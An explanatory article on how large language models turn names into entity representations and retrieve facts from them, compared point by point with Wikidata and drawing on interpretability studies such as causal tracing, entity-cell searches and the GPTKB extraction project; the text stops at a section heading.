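# How language models organise facts around entities, and how far this resembles a knowledge base

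## Entities, facts and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Training on a large amount of writing also enables it to answer many factual questions. For example, given "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris". The model acquired this fact during training, without anyone entering it by hand, and stores it somewhere in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training gradually adjusted.

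A knowledge base also holds facts, in a form that people can read. It is a database of short statements, called triples or simply facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The subject is an entity, meaning a particular person, place, organisation, work or thing that facts can be about. The object is the attribute that the relation assigns to the entity. Since 2019, researchers have compared language models with knowledge bases. The comparison can mean that people can query both for facts, or that both arrange facts in a similar way. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, and it is easy to mistake it for evidence of the second.

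### An entry in Wikidata

Wikidata is the free knowledge base that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. *Wikidata in brief* (Lih, 2018) uses its entry for Marie Curie as an example. The entry has the identifier Q7186, a label ("Marie Curie"), a short description ("French-Polish physicist and chemist") and two aliases, "Maria Salomea Skłodowska" and "Maria Skłodowska-Curie". It then lists statements about her. One gives her field of work as chemistry, which the database represents as Q7186, P101, Q2329, because relations and objects have their own identifiers. Another records her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, with the year 1911 attached.

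Every statement is attached to Q7186 rather than to the name, so an editor could change the label without detaching any of them. Entities can also share a label. Wiki Education's *A Wikidata item* lists a British painter, an American engineer and an American cricketer who are all called Douglas Adams, like the novelist. Each has a separate number, and the description helps a human reader pick the right one.

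Wikidata stores each statement on the page of its subject, so Curie's page links to chemistry, but the page for chemistry need not list any chemists. A reader can still get from chemistry to Curie by searching for "field of work: chemistry", because Wikidata's help pages describe a keyword that limits a search to items with a certain statement. Chemistry is also an item with its own statements, which the reader can follow in turn.

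### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. For example, "France" is usually one token and "Skłodowska" several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with every token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities for the next token.

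Each layer contains attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, often called a "feed-forward layer"). Attention copies information between positions. In models that generate text from left to right, it can only copy information forwards, so in "Marie Curie was born in", the position of "Curie" can hold information about both words of the name, but the position of "Marie" can't. This is why so many experiments study the vector at the last token of a name, the entity representation.

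The MLP processes each position separately, and its arithmetic almost exactly matches that of a memory with keys and values, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed. It consists of thousands of neurons. Neuron number i has a key kᵢ, the input pattern that triggers it, and a value vᵢ, the vector that it then writes. The layer multiplies the incoming vector x by each key, applies a function f that in the simplest version turns negative results into zero, and adds up the values in those proportions:

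MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + f(x · k₃) v₃ + …

An invented layer with three neurons illustrates the mechanism. Suppose x has three numbers, which record whether the text is about France, whether a capital city should come next, and whether the text is about Japan. "The capital of France is" then gives x = (1, 1, 0). Suppose also that each value is a set of scores for the words Paris, Tokyo and Lyon.

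| Neuron | Key | f(x · k) | Value (Paris, Tokyo, Lyon) | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, −1) | 2 | (3, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

The total is (7, 0, 1), so Paris has the highest score. "The capital of Japan is" gives x = (0, 1, 1), which activates only neuron 2, and Tokyo has the highest score, with 6. In a real model, the values are vectors in the residual stream, and the coordinates of x rarely have such clear meanings. But even this toy example can store information in different ways. Neuron 1 responds most strongly when the prompt both mentions France and asks for a capital, so in effect it stores a single fact, while neuron 3 responds to France whatever the question. A neuron that responds this way to one entity across many prompts is called an entity cell, and the next section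 examines the evidence that real models have them.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters and 4,096 neurons per MLP layer. They sampled 160 keys and retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that triggered each key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the higher layers were more often topics, such as television shows. Neither kind of pattern is a fact about an entity. The experiment supports a modest form of the memory reading, in which a pattern goes in and a vector comes out, but leaves open whether neurons store triples.

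A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. The layer's output blended contributions from many neurons, so the results don't suggest that each fact has its own neuron. The model is small and old, but researchers have continued to interpret layers as memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula and rates these memories nearly as interpretable as sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that researchers train to break activations into readable parts.

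### Probing and intervention

Probing is one of two basic ways to study activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. A researcher runs the model on many texts, saves the vectors from one layer and position, and trains a small classifier to predict something from them, such as the country in which a city lies. If the classifier succeeds on cities that were absent from its training data, the vectors contain the information, but it might be a by-product that no later layer uses. A powerful enough classifier can also work out for itself a good deal that the vectors hold only in raw form.

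In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation while the model runs and compares the answers. For instance, one can run the model on "The capital of Japan is", save the vector at "Japan" from one layer, and substitute it for the vector at "France" in the same layer during a second run on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Tokyo, the model was using that position at that layer. One can also set a neuron to zero and see which answers disappear. Unlike probes, interventions give causal evidence. However, crude damage to a network will destroy almost any answer, so a lost answer means little unless the researcher also checks that unrelated answers survive.

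### Asking a model for facts

In much of the literature on language models as knowledge bases, researchers ask a model questions and mark its answers, without using either method. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) began this line of work in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* with BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks. They turned triples into sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and defined a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object. On about 34,000 Wikidata facts, the largest BERT, with 340 million parameters, ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on average across relations. A conventional program for extracting triples from text scored 33.8%, but it was given sentences known to state the facts and generous help in matching names to entities.

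This was a striking result for a model with no training on the task, but it was uneven. BERT scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" and 24.3% on relations where both sides can have many partners. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might merely have learned which objects tend to occur near which subjects. Later tests gave this warning some support. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements to the prompts. Today's models are far larger and these scores are out of date, but researchers still use the definition of knowing a fact by the answer alone.

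The test also covered only objects that were single tokens in a shared vocabulary of about 21,000. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, named two requirements for going further: a model must be able to store a large number of facts about a large number of entities, and a user must be able to query them. To measure capacity, they generated sentences from Wikidata triples and trained models to memorise them. A transformer with a dedicated vocabulary entry for every entity memorised 97% of five million statements about a million entities. Another, which had to write out each entity's ordinary name, memorised 90% of ten million statements and did worst on long, rare names. A model that had memorised where somebody was born could often answer a close paraphrase without further training, but needed between 5 and 100 training examples for looser ones.

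Both requirements concern a model's inputs and outputs, so a model could meet them however its facts are arranged internally. Heinzerling and Inui had to add the dedicated vocabulary entry, which serves the same purpose as a Q number.

Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, doubted that models could replace knowledge bases, even if judged only by their answers. GPT-3 continued "Turing was a famous" with "mathematician", "computer" and "code", mixing up Alan Turing with the Turing machine. They also objected that nobody can list what a model contains, because it assigns some probability to everything. Razniewski later took part in the most ambitious attempt to produce such a list.

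That project, GPTKB, starts from one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The program asks a model for triples about him, picks out the named entities among the objects, asks about each of those, and repeats. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that the first run, on GPT-4o-mini, produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities for $3,500. The next version, described in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4.1 to produce 100 million triples, and an automated check against the web judged 75.5% of them true. The latest version, GPTKB 2.0, used GPT-5.1 to produce 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that this run cost $6,992 and took 70 days. An automated check judged 92.8% of the triples true, and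 a smaller human check put the figure at 94.5%.

Some of that improvement probably comes from the way triples are checked. Version 2.0 gives each entity a description, so the checker can tell whether a triple about "Munich" means the city or the film. When *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) withheld the subject's description, the automated figure fell to 80.0%.

The triples and identifiers come from the program, so they are not evidence of how the model stores facts. The prompt in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) instructs the model to include at least one "instanceOf" triple for every named entity and to put each object in a separate triple. Earlier versions of GPTKB used the name as the identifier, so the same city had two entries, *Paris* with 115 statements and *Paris, France* with 164. In version 2.0, a second model, GPT-5-mini, decides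 whether each new name belongs to an existing entry, which reduced about 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. A comparison run without this step listed 365 members of the Eurozone, while the run with it listed 30, nine more than the actual number.

Hu and colleagues infer from such duplicates that language models "natively possess no representation of entities", but their evidence does not establish this. They did not examine GPT-5.1's activations, and a model could have an internal vector for Paris and still write the name in two ways. Clean triples would not prove that a model has entity representations either, because a model that stores nothing by entity could also produce them. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) presents extraction as a way to "reverse-engineer internals" of closed models. That description is fair if "internals" means the facts a model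 will state, but those facts do not show how the model stores them.

### Five properties to look for

The claim about storage needs separate tests. Wikidata has five properties that researchers can look for in a model, and a model may have only some of them.

1. An entity has one identifier, whatever name the text uses. In a model, "Marie Curie" and "Maria Skłodowska-Curie" should lead to much the same internal state, and two people named Douglas Adams to different ones.

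2. The way to a fact leads through its subject. If this holds in a model, replacing the entity representation of France with that of Japan should change the answers about capital, currency and language together. A model could instead group its facts by relation, or hold them one by one as neuron 1 does in the toy layer.

3. Search works from either end. A model that has learned from its training text who somebody's mother is should also be able to name the mother's child. In GPTKB v1.5 most marriages appear under only one of the spouses, though this could just mean that GPT-4.1 left the marriage off one of two long lists.

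4. An editor can change one fact alone. The corresponding test is knowledge editing, which means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for a chosen fact, and then checking the other answers. Wikidata itself promises no more than this. If an editor moved the capital of France to Lyon, any separate statement that Paris is the capital would stay as it was until somebody corrected it. A model that ignores the consequences of an edit is, in that one respect, behaving like a database.

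5. Links form chains, because the object of one statement can be the subject of the next. A query can go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For a model, the test is whether it answers "the capital of the state containing Dallas" by way of an internal representation of Texas, and whether the answer changes when a researcher replaces Texas with another state.

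## How a name becomes an entity inside the model

An entity in Wikidata has a single identifier, such as Q7186, but a language model usually receives a name in pieces, and the pieces can be arbitrary. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b (2023) splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four, as Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues note in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). Before a model can treat a name as an entity, it has to combine the pieces into one unit, which researchers call detokenization, and link that unit to the right entity among those that share the name.

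### Joining the pieces

Some of the evidence that models join the tokens of a name comes from the loss of information about those tokens. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify a token or one of its neighbours from the vector at that token's position. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, they soon could not identify the previous token as "Star", or even the current token as "Wars". The same drop occurred at the last token of ordinary multi-token words, but not at other tokens.

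This suggests that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole, though a failing probe can't show what that representation is. The drop is also unreliable in individual cases. Feucht and colleagues used it to list the units that Llama-2-7b forms in 500 Wikipedia articles. Of the about 1,800 sequences they obtained, 44.9% were real multi-token words or names, and the list contained under 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the listed sequences were real words or names.

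Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested directly whether a single vector can represent a whole multi-token word. They took the vector at the word's last token and used it as an input vector in a new prompt that asked Llama2-7B to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the full word.

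They also showed that joining the pieces of a name matters for recalling facts. Llama2-7B named the capital for 95% of countries whose names were single tokens, and for 88% when they split those names in two. Accuracy fell to 41% when they then deleted the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, which occurred in only about 5% of the layers. Deleting the same number of random MLP outputs lowered it to 74%. So the MLP layers do more than pass the pieces along. It is less clear how much of the drop came from removing the name, because an MLP output that resembles "France" could also carry facts about France.

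A more recent study, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), breaks the process into two steps. The researchers cut ordinary single-token words in two and measured how closely the model's late-layer vector for the cut word matched its vector for the whole word, with 1 being a perfect match. Llama2-7B scored 0.91 on "po" + "or" but 0.48 on "err" + "or". In 6,409 such pairs, which shared a second piece, the researchers copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the second layer's attention output moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word. In pairs that shared a first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, while copying the same layer's MLP output moved it 53%.

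When a word is split into pieces, attention brings information about the earlier pieces to the position of the last one, and the MLP combines it with the information already there. Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. Words split into more pieces needed more layers, but Llama2-7B had mostly combined even six pieces by layer 6 of 32. The process can also fail. Given "advance" + "d", the model continued with "raft", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word.

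They also multiplied the MLP's output by factors between 0 and 4. The match improved smoothly up to the normal strength and then declined. They conclude from the absence of any jump that the layer doesn't look words up in a discrete key-value memory. The test is evidence against an all-or-nothing lookup, but it is weaker evidence against the graded memory in the toy layer above, where a neuron can write its value weakly or strongly. The test also changes the output only after any lookup has happened.

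A more important limit here is that the method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison. This excludes most surnames, so it is still unknown whether "Skłodowska" goes through the same two steps.

### Getting the name back out

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, used real names from news text, where the median name had three tokens. For each layer, they trained one extra vector solely to prompt the model to write out a name, then gave the model this vector together with the entity representation. The best models, which included Microsoft's Phi-2 from 2023, reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly.

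A vector retains names, or at least familiar sequences, better than random tokens. When Morand and colleagues repeated the training in Phi-2 with random three-token sequences in place of names, the model reproduced only 9% of them. How often a name occurred in a large collection of training text mattered more than its number of tokens. For rare names, the last token's vector often wasn't enough, but when the original text was also in view, Phi-2 could copy the name from it and got 93% right.

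This is consistent with the erasure result, because a vector can identify a name without keeping its pieces in a form that a simple probe can read. The model would then generate the pieces again when it writes the name, as it does for any word.

Success at this task is not quite the same as identifying the entity. The scoring counts "New York City" as a failure if the text had "NYC", but a perfect entity identifier wouldn't record which name the text had used. Morand and colleagues also found that when they averaged the vectors of all of a name's tokens instead of using only the last one, Phi-2 reproduced more names, but a simple mapping from landmarks to their countries worked less well. The spelling of "Eiffel Tower" is spread over its tokens, while the model's information about the tower is more concentrated at the end.

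### Telling entities apart

Like Wikidata, a language model has to handle both entities that share a name and entities that have several names. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how well the vectors in five models handle both. They tested GPT-2, from 2019, and four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B). They used about 164,500 sentences mentioning 7,877 entities, with each mention labelled with the entity it referred to. For example, "Oxford" referred to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency six times each.

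Sakata and colleagues averaged the vectors of each entity's mentions, then assigned every mention to the nearest average. Suppose there are ten mentions each of Barack and Michelle Obama, and two of Barack's land nearer to Michelle's average. Her cluster then has twelve members, ten of them correct, so its purity is 10/12. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that land in its own cluster, which for Barack is 8/10. Across both people, purity and inverse purity are each 0.9, and so is their harmonic mean, the F1 score. The researchers calculated F1 at each level of difficulty and combined the scores into one number with a maximum of 1. Difficulty depends on how evenly the mentions divide among the candidates for shared names, and on how different the spellings are for aliases.

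| Vectors (20 dimensions) | One name, several entities | One entity, several names |
|---|---|---|
| Random, new for every mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Random, fixed for each name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| FastText (word vectors without context) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2, best layer | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 0 (input) | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
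| Llama-2 7B, layer 32 (last) | 0.88 | 0.64 |

At layer 0, a vector contains only the token, so the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state look alike. By layer 8, mentions of the two form separate groups. Most of the gain in distinguishing entities that share a name appears after a single layer. Recognising aliases of the same entity takes more layers. The score for aliases passes 0.8 only at layer 5 and then declines in the later layers, perhaps because those layers work on predicting the next word instead.

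The rise from 0.38 to 0.87 on shared names is less impressive than it looks, because random vectors reach 0.67 on that test, which Sakata and colleagues attribute to coincidence. The baselines also have no access to the rest of the sentence. A vector that only encoded some of the surrounding words would tend to separate sentences about Atlanta from sentences about Tbilisi, without representing either Georgia as an entity. The alias test is harder to pass by accident, and the larger models clearly beat FastText on it, although GPT-2 barely does.

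The method also affects what the scores mean. Sakata and colleagues first reduced every vector to 20 dimensions, because random vectors score 0.99 on the full dataset with 4,096 dimensions but only 0.01 with 20. They chose the 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. Llama-2 7B still scores 0.91 after this reduction, so 20 dimensions can hold the information that distinguishes thousands of entities, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses those dimensions. FastText, after the same treatment, scores 0.85 on the full dataset, where most names are easy.

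The model also read each sentence twice, and the vector came from the second reading, so it could reflect words that come after the name, such as "Tbilisi" in "Georgia's parliament met in Tbilisi". The scores therefore show what a model can work out about a name from the whole sentence, which may be much more than it can work out when the name first appears.

An intervention by Sakata and colleagues gives some support to the idea that later layers can use the information. For example, they inserted the vector for San Diego into a question that asked Llama-2 13B whether "X" meant San Diego or San Francisco. The wrong option was always the entity with the most similar vector. With vectors from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It was somewhat more accurate for entities with better-separated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.18.

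Very different aliases remain a problem. Saski Baskonia, a Spanish basketball team that has also played as Taugrés, had an F1 score of only 0.5 in Llama-2 7B. Sakata and colleagues asked the same model when organisations were founded and where they have their headquarters, using various names for each. The most common answer accounted for an average of 71% of replies for 20 organisations with similar names, but only 39% for 20 with dissimilar names. Wikidata would return the same statement for every alias on the entry, so the models only partly resemble a knowledge base in this respect.

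### Marking a name as known or unknown

A database returns no result for a person it doesn't contain. A language model always produces a next token, so it needs another way to avoid inventing an answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that Google's Gemma 2 models, released in 2024, mark names as familiar or unfamiliar.

"Do I Know This Entity?" tested language models on basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The study then used sparse autoencoders to break the model's internal vector at the end of each name into separate directions, and looked for directions that were active for one group and inactive for the other. The directions that best separated the groups did so for all four kinds of entity and lay in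 the middle of the network, around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model. A direction for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", and one for unknown entities was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect behaviour by adding them to the activations of the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities of each kind, and also made it decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and the model gave a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Refusals became much rarer when the researchers changed the weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction. This test is more informative than the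 additions, which were about twice as large as the model's own vector at that point and might have disrupted the model for other reasons. The researchers used random directions of the same strength as a control. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The same direction marks a player and a film, so it can't distinguish one entity from another. It is more like a flag that some entry exists, and it can be wrong. It seems to affect whether the model answers at all, since adding the "unknown" direction also weakened the attention that normally carries attributes away from the name.

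### A neuron for each entity?

The closest thing to a Q number would be an entity cell, a single neuron that responds to one entity under any name. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for such neurons. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person. The results were by far the clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model that Alibaba released in 2024.

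They used 200 popular entities, mainly countries, cities, famous people and films, from a question set called PopQA. For each, they gave the model short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded the activation a of every neuron at the last token of the name. Because some neurons are always more active than others, they compared each activation with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 general prompts:

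z = (a − μ) / σ

They then scored each neuron by how strongly and how consistently it responded to the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

Here ε is one millionth, and prevents division by zero. A neuron with z-values of 10 and 12 on two prompts has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. Another neuron, with values of 20 and 4, has a higher mean of 12 but a standard deviation of 8, so it scores only 18. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

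For 198 of the 200 entities, the candidate was in the first six layers (0 to 5). The two exceptions were *Power* and *Saw*, titles that are also everyday words. This fits well with the other evidence that a name becomes an entity in the early layers.

One weakness of the score is that Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with values of 2.000 and 2.002 would score about 4,000, far above both neurons in the example, even though its response is weak and the agreement might be luck. With more than half a million neurons to choose from, some chance matches are likely. But luck can't explain the overall pattern, because chance matches would be scattered over all 28 layers. The instruction-tuned version of the model also had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

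#### Suppressing and activating the cells

A neuron can score highly and still fire for other entities, so the case for entity cells depends on interventions. In the first, Yona and colleagues multiplied each candidate neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. For the Barack Obama cell (neuron 10,941 in layer 2), a factor of −3 reduced the model's normalised recall score for facts about him to 0.123, where 1 is normal. The recall score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They classed 131 of the 200 candidates as "trustworthy", using criteria that also included checks that the model hadn't collapsed.

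They regard this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall, but multiplying by a negative number does more than remove a neuron. In the toy layer of the previous section, neuron 3 added (1, 0, 1) to the scores for Paris, Tokyo and Lyon. Setting it to zero changes the total from (7, 0, 1) to (6, 0, 0). Multiplying it by −3 gives (3, 0, −3), because the neuron now lowers the scores for Paris and Lyon. Similarly, the test at −3 shows that facts about Obama depend on the direction the Obama cell writes in, and that facts about Trump don't. The model might still recall facts about Obama reasonably well if the cell were only set to zero.

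The second intervention ran in the opposite direction. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and then activated the missing entity's cell. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. With the names in place, the model correctly answered 109 of 262 questions about the entities with trustworthy cells, and those 109 became the test set. Activating the right cell produced correct answers to 69 of them (63.3%). The average vector alone produced two correct answers (1.8%), and so did activating another entity's cell.

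It is hard to see how one neuron could raise the score from two questions to 69 unless later layers use its output as a sign of the entity. The question about the spouse contains no part of Obama's name, and the neuron was selected without any reference to his wife. This suggests that the neuron works more like an identifier than a record of facts, and that the facts come from elsewhere.

The figure of 63.3% is nevertheless a best case. Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from its average, and reported the one that worked best, which they acknowledge could be optimistic. The higher strengths may also be far outside the range that occurs in normal text. The percentage covers only questions that the model could already answer, about entities whose neurons had passed the first test. By a separate criterion, based on the probability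 of the right answer, activating one neuron worked for 74 of the original 200 entities (37%).

#### Other names and other models

An entity's identifier should stay the same when its name is written differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. The FBI case is the most interesting because the abbreviation and the full name look almost nothing alike. But these are three very famous entities, and the weak results for aliases such as Taugrés came from a much larger sample, though in different models.

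An identifier should also belong to only one entity. Among the 200 entities, three pairs share a neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the search uses the end of the name. Japan and the Empire of Japan both passed the suppression test with the same neuron, so that neuron can't distinguish between them. Mexico and New Mexico also end in the same word but have different neurons. Still, some of these neurons appear to respond to a word in the name rather than to the entity.

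The results were much weaker outside Qwen2.5. The table shows how many of the 200 entities had a cell that passed the suppression test, and how many of those also passed the injection test when Yona and colleagues could activate up to five neurons.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
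| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the last four models, the candidate neurons were spread more widely and lay deeper, and the top neuron stayed the same for only 30% to 50% of altered names. In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also damaged recall of the control entity. Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, gave mixed results. Its candidates again lay in the early layers, but the comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues showed London and Paris, which separated more cleanly. They suggest that differences in training data might explain why the cells are much easier to find in Qwen2.5.

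#### Too few neurons

Simple arithmetic rules out a separate neuron for every entity. The neuron numbers in Qwen2.5-7B go up to at least 18,938, so a layer has about 19,000 neurons and the first six layers have about 114,000. Wikidata has more than 100 million items, or nearly 900 for each of those neurons. No model of this size can answer questions about all of them. But if it could recall something about even a tenth of the 1.6 million entities in GPTKB 2.0, which came from a more capable model, it would need 160,000 separate neurons, more than its first six layers contain. Those layers also have to join word pieces and process the rest of the text.

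There are too few neurons among 114,000 to give every Wikidata item its own, but they form about 6.5 billion pairs, so a model could give every item its own pair and have most of the pairs left over. A model could still have dedicated neurons for a few hundred or a few thousand very common entities, and Yona and colleagues tested only popular ones. It must represent most other entities as patterns over many neurons, each of which also contributes to the patterns of other entities.

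## How facts are read from the entity representation

When a left-to-right transformer reads "Beats Music is owned by", attention can't carry information from "is owned by" back to the name. The vector at "Music" would therefore be the same if the sentence continued with "was founded in", and it has to serve any continuation. If the model retrieves facts about Beats Music at that position, it can't select only the one needed to complete the sentence.

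The architecture doesn't require retrieving anything at the name, though. The model could put only an identifier there, like a Q number, and look up the owner at a later position, where the relation is available. Experiments are needed to find out which it does.

The argument also fails when the relation comes first. In "The owner of Beats Music is", attention can carry "owner" to the position of "Music", and the model could look up only the owner there. Many ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", have this word order. A prompt that opens with a list of other companies and their owners has the same effect, because the list indicates the relation before the name appears.

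### Restoring a damaged name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find the activations on which a factual answer depends. They used 1,000 factual statements and GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. For each statement, they ran the model in three ways:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save its activations.
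2. They add random noise to the input vectors of the name's tokens, which makes the correct answer, "Seattle", less probable.
3. They add the noise again but put back one saved vector, from one position and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 60% in the normal run, 10% with the noise and 35% after the restoration. The noise then lowers the probability by 50 percentage points, and restoring the vector recovers 25 of them. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. When Meng and colleagues restored only the output of MLP layers at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last position of the prompt.

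A vector that only identified the Space Needle would also pass this test, because later layers could look up the city from the identifier. A further experiment by Meng and colleagues helps to separate the two cases. They again restored a vector at the name, but held the MLP outputs there at their damaged values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with the attention outputs produced no such contrast. So the middle MLP layers add something at the name that the answer depends on, and MLP processing there in later layers matters little.

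Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers take in an encoding of the subject and write out memorised properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They based an editing method on this idea. But the weights don't necessarily hold the fact at the place where restoring an activation helps. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites earlier evidence that edits don't always work best at the locations found by this kind of test.

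### From the name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from the name to the end of the prompt. They used GPT-2 XL again, along with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, with about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They describe recall in three steps:

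1. MLP layers enrich the vector at the name's last token with information about the entity.
2. Attention passes information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, extract the matching attribute from the name and write it at the last position.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that block parts of the computation. The first two rows of the table cover GPT-2, and the other two cover both models.

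| What the researchers blocked | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early MLP outputs at the name's last token, ten layers at a time | The attribute rate at the name fell by about 88% |
| Attention outputs at the same token, ten layers at a time | The attribute rate fell by less than 30% |
| Attention from the last position to the words outside the name | The probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45% |
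| Attention from the last position to the name, in middle and upper layers | The probability of the answer fell by up to 60% |

The words outside the name mattered in earlier layers than the name did, so Geva and colleagues concluded that the model processes the relation before it extracts the fact. The last token of the name mattered most, since the prediction usually stayed the same when the prompt's final position could attend to that token but to no other part of the name.

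#### What enrichment adds

The attribute rate measures how much of the information at a position relates to the entity. Geva and colleagues used the model's output step to turn the vector at that position into scores for every token in the vocabulary. They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, leaving out common words. In GPT-2, the rate was 4.1% for the average of the name's input vectors, but close to 50% for the vector at the name's last token in the upper layers. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

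This is good evidence that the model does more than attach an identifier to the name. However, the Wikipedia list contained over a thousand tokens for an average entity, so the measure counts loose associations as well as facts. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which a database would not return for most questions about him.

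In cases where attention extracted the right answer, that answer's average rank at the entity's name was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Attention then moved it to first place, so extraction involves more than copying the top-ranked token.

#### What attention extracts

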